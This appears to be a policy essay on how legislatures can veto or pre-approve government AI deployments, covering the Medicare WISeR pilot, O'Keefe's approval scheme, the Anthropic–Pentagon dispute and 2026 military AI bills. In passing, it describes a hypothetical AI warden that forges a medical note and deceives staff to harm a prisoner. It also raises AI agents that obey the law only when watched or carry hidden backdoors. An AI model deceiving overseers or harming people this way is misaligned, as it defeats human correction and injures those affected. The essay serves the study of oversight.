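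In 2026, a Medicare pilot called WISeR was a test of whether a legislature could cancel an AI deployment after it had begun. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The pilot was due to start in six states on 1 January. Under it, private companies use AI and similar tools to review claims for selected treatments. Doctors can ask a company for approval in advance or have it review the claim before Medicare pays. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Licensed clinicians must make the final decision to refuse.

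The Department of Health and Human Services announced the pilot in a July 2025 notice but did not submit it to Congress under the Act, because the department regarded the notice as guidance. When an agency doesn't submit a document, members of Congress can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the document is a rule. If GAO says it is, Congress treats that opinion as a substitute for the submission. Four Democratic senators asked GAO about the notice in December 2025, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

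GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (12 May 2026) found that the notice was a rule, whether or not it was also guidance. The department had argued that the pilot changed nobody's rights because the coverage criteria stayed the same. GAO replied that the notice moved decisions from Medicare's existing contractors to companies that would use new technology and profit from savings, which could affect which claims succeed. GAO did not need evidence that the AI had wrongly refused anyone. The Act requires agencies to submit a rule before it takes effect, so GAO has to judge likely effects in advance.

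Democrats introduced a disapproval resolution eight days later. On 16 July the Senate refused to take it up by 46 votes to 50, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). The vote followed party lines, as Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reported. By then more than a year had passed since the notice, and more than six months since the pilot's start date. The minority had forced every senator present to take a public position on an AI deployment, which is worth something, but the pilot survived. (A House committee had voted in June to end it, according to Olsen (2026), in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, but that was the committee that controls spending.)

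GAO's reasoning would apply to some other AI systems, but probably not all. GAO weighed the companies' pay and the transfer of authority as well as the technology. If the Social Security Administration announced that AI would replace its disability examiners, that would change who decides, and GAO would probably call the announcement a rule. If the agency gave its examiners a tool that drafts decisions for them to sign, it could argue that it had only changed its internal procedure. That argument would be stronger if the tool only sorted files into a queue.

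Other deployments fall outside the Act more clearly. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Act excludes decisions about individual cases, actions of the president, and some actions that agencies take with the president's delegated powers. GAO has also held that a notice creating a new system of records was not a rule, because it followed from a policy decision the agency had already made. An agency that adds an AI system to an existing programme could make a similar argument. If the agency announces nothing, Congress may have no agency statement to disapprove.

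A citizen also cannot easily force an agency to submit a rule to Congress. In principle, a rule cannot take effect until Congress receives it. But the Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it, and most courts that have considered this clause have read it to prevent lawsuits over a failure to submit.

Even a successful disapproval would cancel the whole rule. Senators can't amend the resolution, so they could not have kept WISeR's advance approvals and removed only the AI. The Act treats a cancelled rule as though it had never taken effect, which would leave Medicare to work out what to do about claims the companies had already refused. It also bars the agency from reissuing a rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress authorises it, but it doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the same programme with a different model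 and contractor would count.

### Where no president has to sign

In Britain, ministers make most detailed rules through statutory instruments. Either House of Parliament can annul many of these instruments within 40 days by a simple majority, and the government cannot veto the annulment. Annulment stops any further action under the instrument but does not undo what officials have already done. For a benefits system, this is more practical than the American approach.

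Yet the House of Commons annulled an instrument on paraffin prices in October 1979 and did not annul another in the next 45 years. The government usually has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable, so it can vote down a motion to annul or not make time for one. The unelected House of Lords has the same power but rarely thinks it proper to use it. Removing the executive's veto therefore achieves little where the executive already controls the chamber. A British department can also often deploy AI under powers it already has, in which case there is no instrument to annul.

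The European Parliament is harder for an executive to control, because no government depends on a fixed majority there. It can object to delegated acts, in which the European Commission supplements or amends the less essential parts of EU laws. The Commission cannot veto an objection, and the act normally takes effect only after the period for objections ends. In 2016 members voted 602 to 4 to reject rules on information for retail investors, and the Commission had to rewrite them.

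The European Parliament can block a delegated act of the Commission only if a majority of all its members object, currently 361 of 720, so abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against the objection. In 2022, an objection to the Commission's labelling of some gas and nuclear power as sustainable won 278 votes when it needed 353. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, and Parliament could block such a change. It could not use this power to switch off an AI system that a national tax office runs.

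Some American states have kept a legislative veto by writing it into their constitutions, which avoids the problem in *Chadha*. Iowa's legislature can nullify an agency rule by a majority vote of all the members in each chamber, without the governor's signature. New Jersey's legislature can do the same after it gives the agency 30 days to amend or withdraw the rule and holds a public hearing. The New Jersey legislature used this power in 2014 to cancel a rule that let the state advance some civil servants without competitive exams, and the state's supreme court upheld the cancellation in 2018.

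A veto that rests only on an ordinary statute is less secure than one in a state constitution. In July 2025 Wisconsin's supreme court ruled, by four to three, that a legislative committee could not block agency rules, for much the same reasons as in *Chadha*. Iowa and New Jersey have constitutional vetoes, but these also apply to rules. Either state would have to amend its constitution to cover deployments to be sure that its veto reached an AI system an agency installed without making a rule.

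## Should AI deployments need a legislature's approval first?

Once an AI system is running, a president who wants to keep it needs only 34 senators to stop Congress from cancelling it. In May 2026 Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed having Congress vote before launch instead, for the government functions a president could most easily abuse.

### How the scheme would work

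Congress would first list the "Protected Use Cases", the functions in which AI could threaten the constitutional order and a remedy would come too late. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. Congress would then ban AI in those functions unless a statute explicitly allowed it. Many agencies do none of this work and could continue as they do now. An AI that decides disability claims, for example, would probably need no approval.

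O'Keefe compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which stops the regular armed forces from enforcing domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. His ban would have at least two standing exceptions. One might cover "narrow" AI, which does a single limited task, because he thinks it is unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. Another would cover testing and development, since an agency can't describe a system to Congress in detail before building it. Congress would pay generously for prototypes, partly to attract companies that might otherwise avoid making a product it could reject.

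The president would then send Congress a report describing the models and safeguards, the test results, who may use the system and for what, how overseers can monitor it, and which later changes the agency could make freely. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill to approve that one system. The bill could limit the system's scale, require regular reports, set an expiry date, or void the approval if the agency broke any condition. The ban would still apply to every other system, with penalties modelled on those for officials who spend money without Congress's permission.

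O'Keefe loosely modeled this on Senate confirmation of cabinet members. The Senate doesn't confirm lower-level staff because that would take too much time. But if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head.

### Why *Chadha* is not an obstacle

The Supreme Court struck down the House's veto in *INS v. Chadha* because one chamber had changed a person's legal rights by itself. In O'Keefe's scheme, the ban and each approval are ordinary laws that pass both chambers and then go to the president. If the House declines to pass an approval bill, the ban stays in force. This refusal doesn't change the law, so it doesn't need the agreement of the Senate or the president, and a single chamber can again stop the executive.

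Requiring approval first greatly changes the number of votes needed. The table assumes that the president wants the system, every member votes, and senators may filibuster the approval bill, since O'Keefe proposes no fast track.

| | Votes to stop the system | Votes to let it run |
|---|---|---|
| Congress can cancel it after launch | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
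| Congress must approve it first | 218 representatives or 41 senators | 218 representatives and 60 senators |

Congress made the same switch in 1984, when it rewrote the law on government reorganisations to require a joint resolution approving a president's plan. The law expired within weeks and no president used it, so although it is a precedent for requiring approval, it provides little evidence of how the requirement works in practice.

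A president might still argue that the ban invades executive power. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court described the president's authority over federal investigations and prosecutions as exclusive. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) thought a similar challenge to their own proposal for government AI was weak, but took it seriously because the current Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power. The ban seems fairly easy to defend, since Congress already restricts how investigators work. Since 1968, the federal wiretap law has required them to get a court order before wiretapping in ordinary criminal cases.

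### One system, from prototype to update

O'Keefe's main example is a system that combines purchased data, public web pages, intelligence, security camera footage and forms people have filed, such as mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for further information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. The government has collected all the system's existing data lawfully, and the system would probably find thousands of crimes nobody knew about. It would also let a government search its opponents' records thoroughly and ignore its allies'. Parts of this are already a concern. The research institute Data & Society (2025) objected to merging federal data systems when the public knew little about which records staff at the Department of Government Efficiency could see.

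Suppose the Justice Department builds a prototype. It needs no approval for testing, so whether it needs approval at all depends on what counts as a test. Running the system on ten years of closed cases to see whether it finds the known culprits is clearly a test. But if the department runs it on the current records of everyone in Ohio and 200 investigators follow up the leads, that is a deployment, even though the department could call it a field trial. WISeR, the Medicare pilot that survived a Senate vote in July, is legally a test because it rests on Medicare's power to test new ways of paying for care, yet it handles real claims and is due to run for six years.

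O'Keefe sees this danger and calls the definition "a manageable legislative drafting task". The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, attempts it by exempting testing and experiments only in "a controlled environment". That exemption probably wouldn't cover the Ohio trial, but the bill doesn't settle whether officials may act on the results of a controlled test. A stricter rule would forbid anyone to use a test result against a real person. That could be painful if a test on current records identified a murderer, so it would make sense for tests to use old or invented records.

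The exception for narrow AI could be just as large. The department might buy separate programs to match records, score people and draft warrant applications. Each does one limited task, but together they are the system Congress meant to ban. Congress would have to apply the definition to the combination. Narrow systems can also do serious harm without displacing many officials. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised wrongful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients using little more than income averaging.

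Suppose the tests go well and Congress approves the system for two years, in three court districts, only for fraud against federal programmes. Congress also requires a log of every search. Six months later, the vendor replaces the underlying model. O'Keefe would let Congress allow some changes in advance, such as better cybersecurity and work to "maintain core functionality", and prohibit others, such as adapting the system for riskier uses. Switching to a new model that does the same job could count as maintenance, and so could lowering the threshold for flagging people.

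Such changes can put many more innocent people under suspicion. If the approved version screens 20 million people and flags one innocent person in 10,000, it flags about 2,000 innocent people. If the new version flags one in 1,000, that number rises to about 20,000, even though the system has the same name, purpose and users.

A better law would define a modification by its effects. It could require the agency to repeat the original tests after each change, and to return to Congress if errors rose above a set limit or the system gained new data or looked for new offences. Under *Chadha*, Congress could not let one of its committees approve borderline cases. Nor could it give that job to an official it can remove, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give such officials executive power. Someone in the executive branch would therefore decide first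 whether a change needed a new vote, and might well prefer to avoid one.

### Why a duty to obey the law leaves gaps

O'Keefe had earlier argued in *Law-Following AI* for a general rule that AI agents in sensitive government jobs should refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. The law now places duties only on people and organisations, so the article proposes making AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but not necessarily any rights. An agency could deploy an agent only after the agent had reached a minimum score in testing. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding.

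The article uses an example to show why lawsuits after the event are not enough. A prison warden punishes a prisoner for being rude to a guard by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because the statute covers only "persons". A suit against the medical staff would fail because the AI deceived them, and in some states he can't sue the state either. An AI that refused to forge the note would have prevented the injury.

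The data-merging system shows the limits of this rule. The government could obey every law and still use the system for repression by choosing whom it examines. Selective prosecution is illegal, but under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges it must first show that prosecutors spared similar people. If the system never searched the records of the president's allies, they may have committed the same offences without anyone knowing.

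Lawmakers also wrote existing laws with human limits in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, it is ordinary police work for a detective to read a suspect's public posts, but a system that reads everyone's posts is closer to mass surveillance. Congress could pass a new law to close each gap like this, but O'Keefe expects clever AI systems to be good at finding more gaps.

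By voting on specific systems, Congress can consider qualities it could not define in a statute, such as what O'Keefe calls a system's "character", meaning how it handles moral and legal grey areas. Without such a vote, agencies and vendors may settle many of these matters between themselves. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) argues that dependence on private AI moves policymaking from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, with no public input.

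I find the comparison with confirmation hearings only partly convincing. Senators can examine decades of a nominee's conduct, but a new model has little history beyond its tests. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves ask how anyone can know that an AI agent obeys the law as carefully when nobody is watching as it does when watched, or that it has no hidden "backdoor" that switches off its legal constraints. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) goes further, arguing that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting obedience to the law. These doubts apply to approval too, because Congress would rely on much the same tests. They are a good reason for short first approvals, so that Congress can base renewal on what the system has done.

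### A research office for Congress

Few members of Congress could evaluate such a system themselves. O'Keefe therefore proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, partly modelled on the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. CAIRO would run some of its own tests and check the methods behind tests by agencies and outside evaluators. Members could try prototypes there, and staff with security clearances could study classified systems on secure computers. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to depend on executive bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for this work, because the executive branch would be asking for the approval.

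CAIRO would have separate majority and minority staffs, like a congressional committee, and some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would have strong protection. This split could produce two rival reports on every system, with members believing their own party's. But it would also let the opposition examine a system closely when the majority did not want to.

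The office would still depend on agencies for access. National security agencies do most of their AI work in classified settings, as Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, so the public might never see the evidence behind a vote. Congress would have more leverage than it has over a system already running, because it could refuse to approve any system CAIRO had not been able to test.

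*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a student proposal from Dartmouth College by Verma, Salha and colleagues, would instead give a board of specialists the final say over AI in government institutions. The president would nominate its members and both chambers of Congress would confirm them. The House's role would probably be unlawful, because the Constitution gives the power to confirm officers to the Senate alone. Such a board would understand error rates better than Congress does. But whether the state should search everyone's records for crimes is mainly a political question, and voters couldn't remove the board.

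### Gridlock, lost benefits and obedient majorities

Detailed published replies to O'Keefe's proposal are hard to find, but he raises some of the main objections himself. One is that Congress is too polarised to decide anything, so requiring its approval would in practice be a ban. O'Keefe replies that automating the executive branch without more aggressive congressional oversight would almost certainly be disastrous, and notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. This shows that Congress can make detailed decisions, but those Congresses had a far smaller government to supervise.

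A better reply is that deadlock does less harm in some functions than in others. If Congress never votes on the data-merging system, detectives carry on as they do today. Some crimes that the system would have solved go unsolved, which is a real loss to the victims, but the state keeps only the powers it already had.

A fast track would also help. Since 1974, Congress has often agreed by law to vote on trade agreements by a deadline and without amendments, and it has approved most of those it received. But each chamber can change its own rules, and in 2008 the House suspended the deadline for an agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011. O'Keefe's scheme also has no emergency procedure, so a president facing a sudden threat might use an unapproved system and ask Congress to excuse it afterward.

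Requiring approval first would also make the government lose or delay the benefits of AI. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Congressional Testimony*, told a House committee that government use of AI has meaningful benefits, and *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the government is already falling behind the private sector. *Law-Following AI*, which O'Keefe co-wrote a year before his approval scheme, was sceptical of banning government AI, warning that the government may need trusted AI to monitor other AI and that foreign competitors may not hesitate to use AI.

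O'Keefe's scheme answers much of this objection because it doesn't apply to most agencies. The argument about monitoring is harder to answer, because his list includes domestic intelligence, where an agency might need AI to detect dangerous AI. Congress could approve such defensive systems when it passes the ban.

The opposite worry is that Congress would approve everything. A president whose party controls both chambers might get any system approved, and the vote would make it look more legitimate. Senate confirmation of cabinet nominees is a fair comparison. Between 1960 and 2025, the Senate voted down only one, John Tower in 1989. Others withdrew when they lacked support, as Matt Gaetz did in 2024, so the need for a vote can stop the worst choices without a formal rejection.

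Both failures happened, or nearly happened, to one surveillance law in 2026. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and it also sweeps in messages from Americans. Congress had given the law an expiry date, and *Security Without a Blank Check* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) reported that by 20 August it had been expired for more than two months. In December, Republican leaders and the White House wanted to renew it as part of a large package of must-pass bills. *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (Ball, 2026) reported that the renewal would get little scrutiny and would last at least 18 months. An expiry date means Congress must act to keep a power in force, but Congress can still renew it without a careful debate.

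The timing of the expiry date could make an obedient majority less dangerous. If each approval ended six months after the next congressional election, the president might have to seek renewal from a Congress controlled by the other party. Requiring each approval to cover one bill and one system would also help, but only as long as Congress chose to follow the rule.

No such rule binds a later Congress, and O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress can't dictate the scope of its future approvals. A later Congress could approve every system that the attorney general considers necessary, or repeal the ban. The Insurrection Act is an equally broad exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, because it gives the president wide discretion over when to use troops at home. Repealing the whole ban would take the same number of votes as approving a single system. The scheme is therefore most useful under divided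 government, or when the president's party has a narrow majority and a few of its members are uneasy.

### The bill that comes closest

No bill seems to have adopted O'Keefe's whole scheme. The closest is the military AI bill with the controlled-environment test, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026, according to its text. The main frontier AI bills of late 2026 instead concern the government's power to block companies. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes one of these, the Ban Superintelligence Act.

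It would ban the Pentagon from using fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, with a few exceptions. To field one outside those exceptions, the secretary of defense would need a joint resolution of approval that named the system and its mission. Members would have 30 days to introduce the resolution. If the committee did not act within 20 days, the resolution would go to the full chamber. Senate debate would be limited to ten hours, which would prevent a filibuster, so 51 senators would be enough to pass it. Approval would last three years. These terms partly answer the gridlock objection, but only senators could force the resolution onto the floor, so House leaders could decline to bring it up.

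The bill also departs from O'Keefe's design in ways that seem to weaken it. Congress could not amend the resolution, so it could not add conditions of its own. The resolution's fixed wording identifies the weapon only by the date of the Pentagon's request, which seems to conflict with the duty to name it. The details would be in a classified annex. The ban covers development as well as use, so the Pentagon might be unable to build the prototype it needed to persuade Congress. For other "high-consequence" uses, including help with choosing human targets, a senior Pentagon official would approve the system. Congress would have no veto over these uses, though it would normally get 15 days' notice.

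In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says that when AI could kill civilians with little human involvement, an affirmative vote by Congress is preferable to letting the president waive the limits. A rival bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin relies on such waivers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the exceptions in both bills were strict, but he told the same outlet that a determined Pentagon would always find a way around Congress.

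Gillibrand's bill had no cosponsors when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the defense bill that largely followed language from two other senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It stresses human judgment and responsibility, but Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it also largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

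## Who can say no when AI is used for military force?

Gillibrand's bill would let Congress refuse an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon fields it, but people can also refuse later. Suppose the army wants a drone that patrols 30 square kilometres for an hour and attacks any enemy artillery it finds. A review board or a legislature could veto its fielding, which would keep it out of service. If the drone enters service, people can still veto its use. A commander can decide not to launch it on a particular day, and an operator watching its video might call off the attack on a particular gun.

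The people who decide whether to field a drone have test results, but they cannot know whether families will be sheltering beside the targeted guns on the day of a strike. The operator may be able to see the families and react, but only if the video link works and the drone gives her enough time. Enemies jam these links, which is a large part of why armies want drones that can choose targets themselves.

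Even when people approve every strike, they have little time to review each one. Responsible Statecraft reports that American forces used AI targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten officers dividing the targets among themselves and working without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each. Planners may have picked many of the targets before the war began, which would have left more time for review.

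O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed outdated information in Maven, the military's targeting system, and the officials behind it. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Even an officer with full power to cancel the strike would have needed a reason to doubt the database.

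### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and a legal review. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must give approval before development starts and again before fielding.

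Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The department that wants the weapon also holds the veto over fielding it. The directive doesn't create a veto over each use, because it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Human judgment can come earlier, when engineers set the drone's limits or a commander picks the area. If the army sends the artillery drone over a plain with enemy guns and no civilians, the decision to launch may be enough human judgment, but it probably isn't if refugees are crossing the plain. The directive has no test for cases in between.

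There is a decent argument for leaving "appropriate" vague. For decades, warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a crew that had to approve each burst might lose the ship. Any single standard strict enough for an attack on a house would be too strict for those guns.

The Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons. Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and the anthropologist Roberto González told Responsible Statecraft that the same wording in a Senate bill was a loophole that could make the bill meaningless. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An outsider who thinks a weapon breaks the rule has no obvious way to enforce it, since the directive is internal policy and gives nobody a right to sue.

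The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes a section of the previous year's defence law that requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the defence committees, with the reasons and expected duration. But a committee can't cancel a waiver it dislikes.

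### The Anthropic dispute

With few laws in place, a supplier imposed its own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which would stop suppliers from adding restrictions beyond the law. In a speech that month, he said the department wanted models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The military was already using Anthropic's Claude, including in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

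Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He also argued that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about Americans.

The supply chain risk designation followed on 4 March, although that label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Judge Rita Lin granted the injunction on 26 March, finding that the government was probably retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also observed that the department could simply stop using Claude. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute while it considered the company's challenge. The litigation was still going on in June, according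 to Responsible Statecraft.

The injunction protected Anthropic from punishment, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified networks for all lawful purposes.

### Can a supplier's refusal stand in for a public veto?

The best argument against Anthropic's position is that nobody elected the company and voters can't remove its directors. If a missile manufacturer could choose which enemies its missiles may hit, a private board would be making foreign policy. A company that refuses to help with surveillance could later refuse to help defend an ally because it has customers in the attacking country. Soldiers who had trained on its product could lose it in the middle of a war.

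This argument would be stronger if elected officials had made a decision. Congress had not passed the limits on autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted, and the directive was a policy that Hegseth, an appointed official, could change. "Lawful" therefore excluded very little, and where no statute applied, the department's own lawyers would decide what it meant. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Federation of American Scientists has called the "all lawful purposes" provision nebulous. Anthropic refused to provide its product for uses that Congress had neither approved nor forbidden.

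Anthropic's refusal seems defensible as a stopgap, but it is a poor substitute for a public veto. A supplier that runs the model itself may be able to suspend the service, but its refusal lasts only until the company changes its mind or comes under new ownership. A supplier that depends on government contracts must also resist a customer that can ruin it. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supplies, to force Anthropic to cooperate.

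The refusal may have influenced Congress more than the Pentagon. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that covered both uses Anthropic had refused. When a Senate committee took up similar limits in June, Bloomberg Law headlined its story *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

### A veto for researchers

A proposal from the same month as Slotkin's bill would place the power to refuse even earlier, with the people who do the research. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics statements and impact assessments reveal a lot about military risks but give nobody the authority to act on that knowledge. It proposes that universities and funders set up committees that could halt the transfer or deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication. A committee could act on a credible risk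 of military integration, of surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, or of a breach of international law. There would be appeals and protection against retaliation, and people from the communities most at risk would have as much power as the technical experts.

The paper includes a small mathematical model of why voluntary ethics fails. In a chain of *n* institutions, the enforceable share of responsibility is 0.95^(*n*−1)/*n*, where 0.95 is the assumed chance that each further institution coordinates with the rest. With six institutions, the share is about 13%. The model sets the share at 100% once there is a veto, so the benefit of a veto is an assumption of the model, and the real evidence for it has to come from the precedents.

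The nuclear precedent is weaker than Sahoo and colleagues' paper suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can decline to certify that a state is complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper credits the treaty system with keeping the number of nuclear states to nine, when some forecasts had predicted 20 or 30 by the 1980s. But the agency can't stop a weapons programme. It refers violations to the UN Security Council. The paper describes the sanctions that follow as automatic, but the Council has to vote on them, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

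The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. This system of nuclear controls therefore constrains the strongest military powers least, including the United States, which a researcher who wanted to refuse the Pentagon would be up against. AI would also be harder to inspect, because nuclear inspectors look for uranium and large industrial plants, while an AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes.

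In American biomedical research, institutional review boards have a real veto. They must approve studies on human subjects before the studies begin, and a university's president can't overrule a refusal. Federal money gives universities a strong reason to comply. But the boards exist to protect the people who take part in a study, and Sahoo and colleagues concede that the boards have no authority over later uses of the findings. Under federal rules, boards shouldn't even consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge. The proposal needs the power to stop a face-recognition study because an army might use the results. A review board isn't supposed to do that, although it may stop the researchers from deceiving volunteers.

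The licences that the paper recommends also face a legal obstacle. When the federal government, or a contractor acting with its authorisation, uses a patented invention or copyrighted software without permission, the owner can claim compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. A university licence that banned military use could therefore restrain a private buyer, but the Pentagon could still use the software and pay for it. Researchers who have kept the model private are in a much better position because they can decline to hand it over.

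### What the 2026 bills would forbid

Members of Congress introduced at least six bills on military AI between March and July 2026. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* was the first. Four more followed in June: Gillibrand's bill; Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*; a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed; and Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill, which Axios described in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*.

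The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill largely follows the Coons–Reed bill but also takes substantial parts from the Kelly and Subramanyam bills, so the table includes the committee's text in place of those two.

| Proposal | What it would forbid or require | Who could approve a system or an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, from tracking people in the US without an individual legal basis, and from using lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment | The secretary of defense, for weapons only |
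| Gillibrand | Bans AI from choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons; bans most AI analysis of individual Americans and most autonomous weapons | Congress, for the banned weapons; senior Pentagon officials, for other high-consequence uses |
| Schiff | Makes a named commander accountable for uses of force; bans several kinds of profiling and location tracking | Three senior Pentagon officials acting jointly, with some defensive systems exempt |
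| Senate committee (mainly Coons–Reed and Kelly–Subramanyam) | Requires human judgment and a means of intervention; bans AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Senior Pentagon officials, under the directive's existing review |
| House bill of July | Requires human oversight or approval of lethal force; requires a non-AI check of AI-generated targets for five years | Missile defence is exempt |

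Slotkin's waiver looks strict. The secretary must sign it personally and certify that circumstances are extraordinary and that the weapon goes against the commander's intent no more often than trained human operators do. The waiver lasts at most a year but can be renewed.

The Pentagon might never need the waiver, because the bill bans autonomous lethal force only "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". If the department considers the level appropriate, it can field a weapon without a waiver. The comparison with human error also doesn't account for how often a weapon is fired. At an error rate of 2%, a trained crew that fires 50 times hits one wrong target, while an autonomous system that fires 1,000 times hits 20 and would still qualify for the waiver.

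Schiff's bill goes furthest in naming who is responsible. It requires a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements" and to have ultimate control over the use of force. But the bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command over the weapon, who could be a general far from the battlefield. If the general approves a class of engagements such as "artillery in the eastern sector", there may be no one who can veto individual attacks.

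The bill deals with jamming more directly by barring a drone that loses its radio link from attacking anything an authorised operator has not already selected. This would preserve a human decision when armies most want to do without one, so it is probably the rule in the bill that would most weaken an army. An army that follows it could lose drones and battles to an enemy that doesn't.

The word "or" could make Schiff's bill broader than Gillibrand's. Gillibrand's bill, like the directive, covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets by themselves, while Schiff's covers weapons that can identify, select *or* engage them. Read literally, Schiff's definition would include a gunsight that identifies tanks for a soldier who then decides whether to fire, although the bill elsewhere lists identifying targets as a semi-autonomous function.

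The House bill would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", one supervisor watching 50 drones might satisfy it, even if she never approved any shot. The bill's rule on checking targets is more concrete and addresses the kind of mistake Baker described in Iran. Whether the rule would have saved the school depends on what counts as a non-AI source. If an officer had checked the building against the same outdated database, the check would have confirmed the error.

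### Who decides on nuclear weapons, and who finds out

The proposals agree most on nuclear launch, but they differ on how much AI may do before a launch. Suppose an AI warning system reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends a list of targets, and the president has ten minutes to decide. Slotkin's bill and the committee's text would be satisfied if the president gave the order, because a human would have made the decision. Gillibrand would also forbid AI from selecting the targets. Schiff's bill would forbid the Pentagon from removing humans from actions critical to "informing" the president's decision, so the warning would have to pass through a person before reaching the president.

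None of this gives a second person the power to refuse. The summary of the AI Guardrails Act from Sen. Slotkin's office says the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief". The ban would protect the president's control of nuclear weapons from machines, but it would not change who can stop the president.

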